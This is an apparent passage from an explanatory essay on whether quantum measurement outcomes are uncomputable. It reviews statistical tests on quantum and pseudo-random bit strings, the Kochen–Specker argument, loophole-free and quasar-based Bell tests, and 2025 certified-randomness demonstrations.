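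They go too far in claiming that results under this law would always look patternless. A gap sequence isn't Martin-Löf random, so it has an initial stretch that some program compresses by more than 20 bits. An observer who runs all programs in parallel will eventually find that program. A fair coin has less than a one in a million chance of ever producing such a stretch, so if the law were true, she would eventually find strong evidence against chance. But she can't calculate a deadline for the search. If an algorithm could compute how long to wait for each amount of compression, it would give a Schnorr test that the sequence fails. She therefore has no computable way to count an unsuccessful search as evidence for chance.

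The philosopher Antony Eagle instead defines an event as random for a predictor if her evidence about the present state doesn't change the probability her theory gives the event. Physicists have plenty of evidence that quantum results are random in this sense, since nobody has predicted them better than the Born rule does. Barrett and Huttegger object that this definition makes randomness depend on human abilities, while a collapse theory makes a claim about the world.

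### Looking for uncomputability in the data

No finite string can show whether its source is computable. *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding or removing any finite stretch leaves a computable sequence computable and an uncomputable one uncomputable. Statistical tests can't settle the question either. The sequence formed by joining 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on contains every block of digits with the long-run frequency expected of random digits, yet a short program prints it. Several groups have therefore looked for indirect signs of uncomputability by comparing quantum devices with software.

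*Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (Calude, Dinneen and colleagues, 2010) compared five sources of bits, using ten strings of 2³² bits (about 4.3 billion) from each. Two sources, the commercial device Quantis and a device built in Vienna, were quantum generators that sent photons to a half-silvered mirror. The others were the random-number functions in the programs Mathematica and Maple, and the binary digits of pi. Two of the five tests applied to the strings, one based on entropy and one on checking prime numbers, found no significant differences between the sources.

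The clearest difference came from a test that counts how often each short block of digits occurs. The gap between the most and least common blocks averaged 207,200 for Quantis and 337,100 for Vienna, but only about 40,000 to 60,000 for the three computable sources. A fair coin flipped 2³² times typically gives a difference of about 52,000 between 0s and 1s, so the computable sources were closer to a fair coin than the quantum ones. The two quantum generators also differed significantly from each other. Another test treats the digits as a walk, with a step up for each 1 and a step down for each 0. The walks covered a range of 211,300 steps for Quantis and 152,900 for Vienna, compared with about 105,000 for a fair coin and 82,000 to 125,000 for the computable sources.

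Small imperfections in the Quantis devices would explain the uneven counts and wide walks, and a program could imitate a slightly biased coin as easily as a fair one. The results therefore don't show that no computer could have generated the Quantis strings, although MIT Technology Review reported them as evidence of this.

Later studies relied more on prime numbers. The Solovay–Strassen test checks whether a number n is prime with a quick calculation using n and a smaller number a. For n = 9, we raise a to the fourth power and divide by 9. If a is 2, the remainder is 7, which proves that 9 isn't prime. If a is 8, the remainder is 1, which is also possible for a prime. For any odd number that isn't prime, at least half of the possible choices of a prove that it isn't. Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved in 1978 that if the choices come from a long enough algorithmically random string,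 the test never wrongly identifies a composite number as prime. A computable string has no such guarantee, so researchers hoped that quantum strings would do better.

*Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2018) applied four versions of this idea to 80 strings of 2²⁶ bits from a superconducting quantum device and 80 from each of five computable sources. Two versions found no significant differences. In a third, the quantum strings needed fewer bits than most of the others to expose all 246,683 Carmichael numbers with up to 16 digits, which are particularly deceptive. But when the researchers swapped the 0s and 1s, the quantum strings did worse than the others by about the same amount. Swapping digits can't make an uncomputable string computable, so the researchers attributed the difference to the device's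 bias towards one digit.

In their fourth version of the test, Abbott and colleagues counted how often using a given string led the test to accept a small composite number as prime. The quantum strings differed from those of three of the computable sources, but only before the swap. They reported no conclusive evidence of uncomputability.

Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, reran the four tests with 100 strings of about 1.68 billion bits from each of six sources. They found no evidence of uncomputability. They had little data from one of their two quantum generators, so they repeated each 64,000-bit string more than 26,000 times to reach the full length. The resulting strings are extremely compressible, but two of the four tests didn't distinguish them from the rest. Those two tests are therefore unlikely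 to detect a good pseudo-random generator.

Agüero Trejo and colleagues nevertheless claim to have shown uncomputability experimentally for the first time. They ran the fourth test on ten strings of 2³² bits from an improved superconducting device and from two software generators. On average, the test misidentified 9 as prime 536 times with the quantum strings, compared with 266 and 260 times with the software strings. The difference had a p-value of 0.0047, just under their threshold of 0.005. They count the larger number of errors as an advantage of the quantum device.

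Under the theorem, sufficiently random strings produce no such errors, so it gives no reason to treat errors as a sign of randomness. Kavulich and colleagues treat them as a possible sign of too little randomness. But the theorem rules out errors only for long enough strings, and good random strings do produce some errors with numbers as small as 9. In Kavulich and colleagues' data, which included a quantum generator with almost no bias, errors with the number 9 occurred at a rate of 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ per starting position. Over 2³² positions, that comes to about 258 errors, close to both software results. The result that needs explaining is therefore the superconducting device's, which had twice as many.

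Bias is a likely explanation. The device correctly identified its three energy levels only 95, 88 and 78 percent of the time, and Agüero Trejo and colleagues don't report repeating the test with 0s and 1s swapped.

### The argument from the Kochen–Specker theorem

Even if data can't show that outcomes are uncomputable, a physical argument might. The Kochen–Specker theorem shows that not every possible measurement can have a predetermined, context-independent answer, but it doesn't identify which measurements lack one. Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*, prove a version that does.

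Like the original, it needs at least three distinguishable states, such as an atom's energy levels. With three, a complete measurement asks three yes-or-no questions. The argument has three premises about answers that exist before the measurement:

- They obey the rule that exactly one answer in each complete measurement is yes.
- An answer is the same whichever other questions the experimenter asks with it.
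- If a physicist has prepared the system in state a, the question "is it in state a?" already has the answer yes.

Now take another state, b, which partly overlaps with a, so that the Born rule gives the answer yes a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that the question about b also has the answer yes in advance. Abbott and colleagues follow the consequences through 24 complete measurements that share questions. A yes in any measurement makes the other two answers no, and two answers of no make the third yes. Eventually they reach a measurement in which all three answers are no, which contradicts the first premise. If the answer about b is no instead, the same rules produce a yes for a third state and a similar contradiction follows. The question about b therefore has no answer in advance. (The 2012 proof covers only a range of overlaps, but later versions cover all of them.)

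To show that a series of such results is uncomputable, Agüero Trejo and colleagues need a further assumption, which they call the epr principle, after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Under this principle, if repeated measurements give a computable sequence, the results existed in advance. Since the results about b didn't exist in advance, their sequence can't be computable. In fact, no program can correctly give infinitely many of its digits, even if it can choose which ones. This conclusion holds with certainty, whereas the Born rule alone gives uncomputability only with probability one.

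Kavulich and colleagues call this extra principle mild, but their argument relies mostly on it. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen said that a quantity is real if we can predict it with certainty without disturbing the system. The epr principle requires only that some program would print the results, even if nobody could ever find that program. Someone who believes in pure chance could also reject the principle, because a coin could land heads forever without each result having existed beforehand.

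A believer in hidden generators can accept the EPR principle and reject the second premise. The generator's output for one question may depend on the other questions the experimenter asks, as results in Bohm's theory do. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that this is a consistent way to interpret the theorem. The argument leaves a choice between uncomputable results and results that depend on the other questions asked. It also doesn't cover a photon at a half-silvered mirror, because the photon has only two distinguishable paths.

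### Bell tests without the main loopholes

Experimenters can test whether real particles beat the 75 percent limit on local plans in Alice and Bob's game. Early experiments beat this limit but left two loopholes open. If the detectors were close together, a signal could have passed between them in time to affect the results. If many particles went undetected, the recorded rounds might have been an unrepresentative sample, as in Müller's example of an observer who forgets some of her results.

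In 2015 Bas Hensen, Ronald Hanson and colleagues in Delft closed both loopholes with electrons in two diamonds 1.28 kilometres apart. Each electron emitted a photon, and the photons met at a station between the laboratories. When detectors there registered a particular joint result, the electrons were entangled and a round of the game began. Fast random-number generators then chose the questions, and each laboratory recorded its answer before light could arrive from the other, a trip of about 4.3 microseconds. The analysis counted every round, so missing particles couldn't bias the result.

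The experiment produced only 245 rounds in 220 hours of measurement. The electrons won 196 of them, or 80 percent. The probability that a local plan would do at least that well was at most about 0.039. Later that year, teams in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, published photon experiments with far more rounds and much stronger evidence. In the Vienna experiment, the corresponding probability was below 10⁻³⁰.

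These experiments rule out local plans whether or not a program could generate them. But the questions came from devices in the laboratories, and in a deterministic world those devices might share a cause with the particles.

### Questions chosen by quasars

Physicists have used light from space to select the questions, so that any common cause would have to lie further in the past. In 2018 Dominik Rauch, Anton Zeilinger and colleagues reported a test on the island of La Palma in which two telescopes observed two quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies. Equipment measured whether each photon from a quasar was redder or bluer than a set wavelength, and the result determined the question. A source between the telescopes sent out entangled photons at the same time.

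The light had left one quasar about 7.8 billion years ago and the other about 12.2 billion years ago. The results exceeded the local limit by 9.3 standard deviations. If a common cause had arranged the correlations by influencing the questions, it must have acted at least 7.8 billion years ago. According to Rauch and colleagues, this excludes 96 percent of the region of space and time since the big bang that could have influenced the experiment. They assume that nothing changed the light's colour on its journey to Earth in a way that matched the particles.

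The test didn't close the detection loophole, so its conclusion also depends on the detected photons being a fair sample. In 2018, a team in China closed both the locality and detection loopholes in a separate experiment that used starlight to choose the measurement settings, but it ruled out only common causes from the previous 11 years.

The remaining 4 percent matters most to a superdeterminist, since it includes the early universe. If the starting state of the world determines everything, it also determined the colours of the quasars' photons. Such an experiment can make this correlation seem more contrived, but can't rule it out.

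### What a Bell violation certifies

If the questions are independent and no messages pass between the devices, a high score in the game also limits what anyone could have known about the answers. Suppose a spy, Eve, built Alice's and Bob's boxes. She could program them with a plan and know every answer, but then they would win at most 75 percent of the rounds. If the boxes won every round, Eve couldn't know their answers in advance, because anyone who did could use the boxes to send messages.

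Eve's best strategy is to mix the two kinds of box. To reach the quantum score of 85.4 percent, she can use the planned kind in at most 58.6 percent of the rounds. She knows Alice's answer in those rounds and guesses correctly in half of the others, so she is right 79.3 percent of the time overall. No-signalling alone therefore guarantees about a third of a bit of randomness per answer. If we also assume that Eve's boxes obey quantum mechanics, she can guess correctly only half the time at that score, and each answer contains a full random bit. At a score of 80 percent, Eve could guess correctly up to 90 percent of the time under no-signalling alone, and up to about 87 percent under quantum mechanics.

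Stefano Pironio and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2010 with two ions in traps a metre apart. From 3,016 rounds with a winning rate of about 80 percent, they certified 42 new random bits at 99 percent confidence. Choosing two questions at random in every round used 6,032 bits. Later protocols save most of those bits by repeating the same pair of questions in nearly every round. Abbott and colleagues note in their 2018 study that such devices expand existing randomness, so they need a random seed to start.

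The users don't have to trust the boxes, but they must assume that the boxes are independent of the seed, don't communicate during a round, and don't leak their answers, and that the computer processing the results works correctly.

The certificate limits how well anyone could predict the bits, but it doesn't show whether they had a cause. In Bohm's theory every answer has a cause, but nobody could use the theory to predict the answers better than the Born rule allows. A hidden generator that passed Alice's question to Bob's box would break the assumption that the boxes don't communicate. If a single program produced the whole world, it would also have produced the seed, so the seed might not be independent of the boxes, as the certificate requires it to be.

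### Two demonstrations from 2025

In 2025 Gautam Kavuri, Krister Shalm and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Colorado, reported a public service that publishes random bits certified by a Bell test. In its first 40 days it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, producing 512 bits each time, or about 3.8 million in all. The team calculated that the chance of an attempt succeeding but producing bits that weren't properly random was at most about 2⁻⁶⁴. Several organisations keep linked digital records of how the service turns measurement results into the published bits, so that tampering can be detected.

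The same year, Minzhao Liu, Marco Pistoia and colleagues certified randomness from a single quantum processor, using a protocol proposed by Scott Aaronson and Shih-Han Hung. A customer sends randomly chosen quantum circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit processor, which must quickly return a 56-bit string for each. Under the Born rule, some strings are more likely than others, but their probabilities are very hard to calculate. For a sample of the circuits, the customer uses supercomputers to calculate the probability p that an ideal processor would have returned the string the customer received, and averages 2⁵⁶ × p − 1 over the sample. The average would be about 0 for strings chosen by coin flips and about 1 for strings from an ideal quantum processor.

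The processor took about two seconds per circuit and scored 0.32 over about 30,000 circuits. The customer checked some 1,500 of them, which required computers that together performed 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. From these results, Liu and colleagues certified 71,313 bits of entropy.

This method needs only one device, so nobody has to keep two laboratories from communicating. But the customer has to assume that no cheater could calculate good answers in two seconds with ordinary computers. Liu and colleagues prove security only against a restricted class of cheaters with limited computing power. Nobody has proved that the calculation is as hard as it seems, and the customer must also be able to do it, though not as quickly.

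The two certificates therefore have different implications for a computable world. A program with enough time could simulate each circuit, use a pseudo-random generator to pick a likely string and get a perfect score. The two-second limit wouldn't apply to a program that ran the universe, so a high score is no evidence against a computable world. In the Bell test, extra computing time doesn't help the two boxes if they can't communicate and their plan is independent of the questions.
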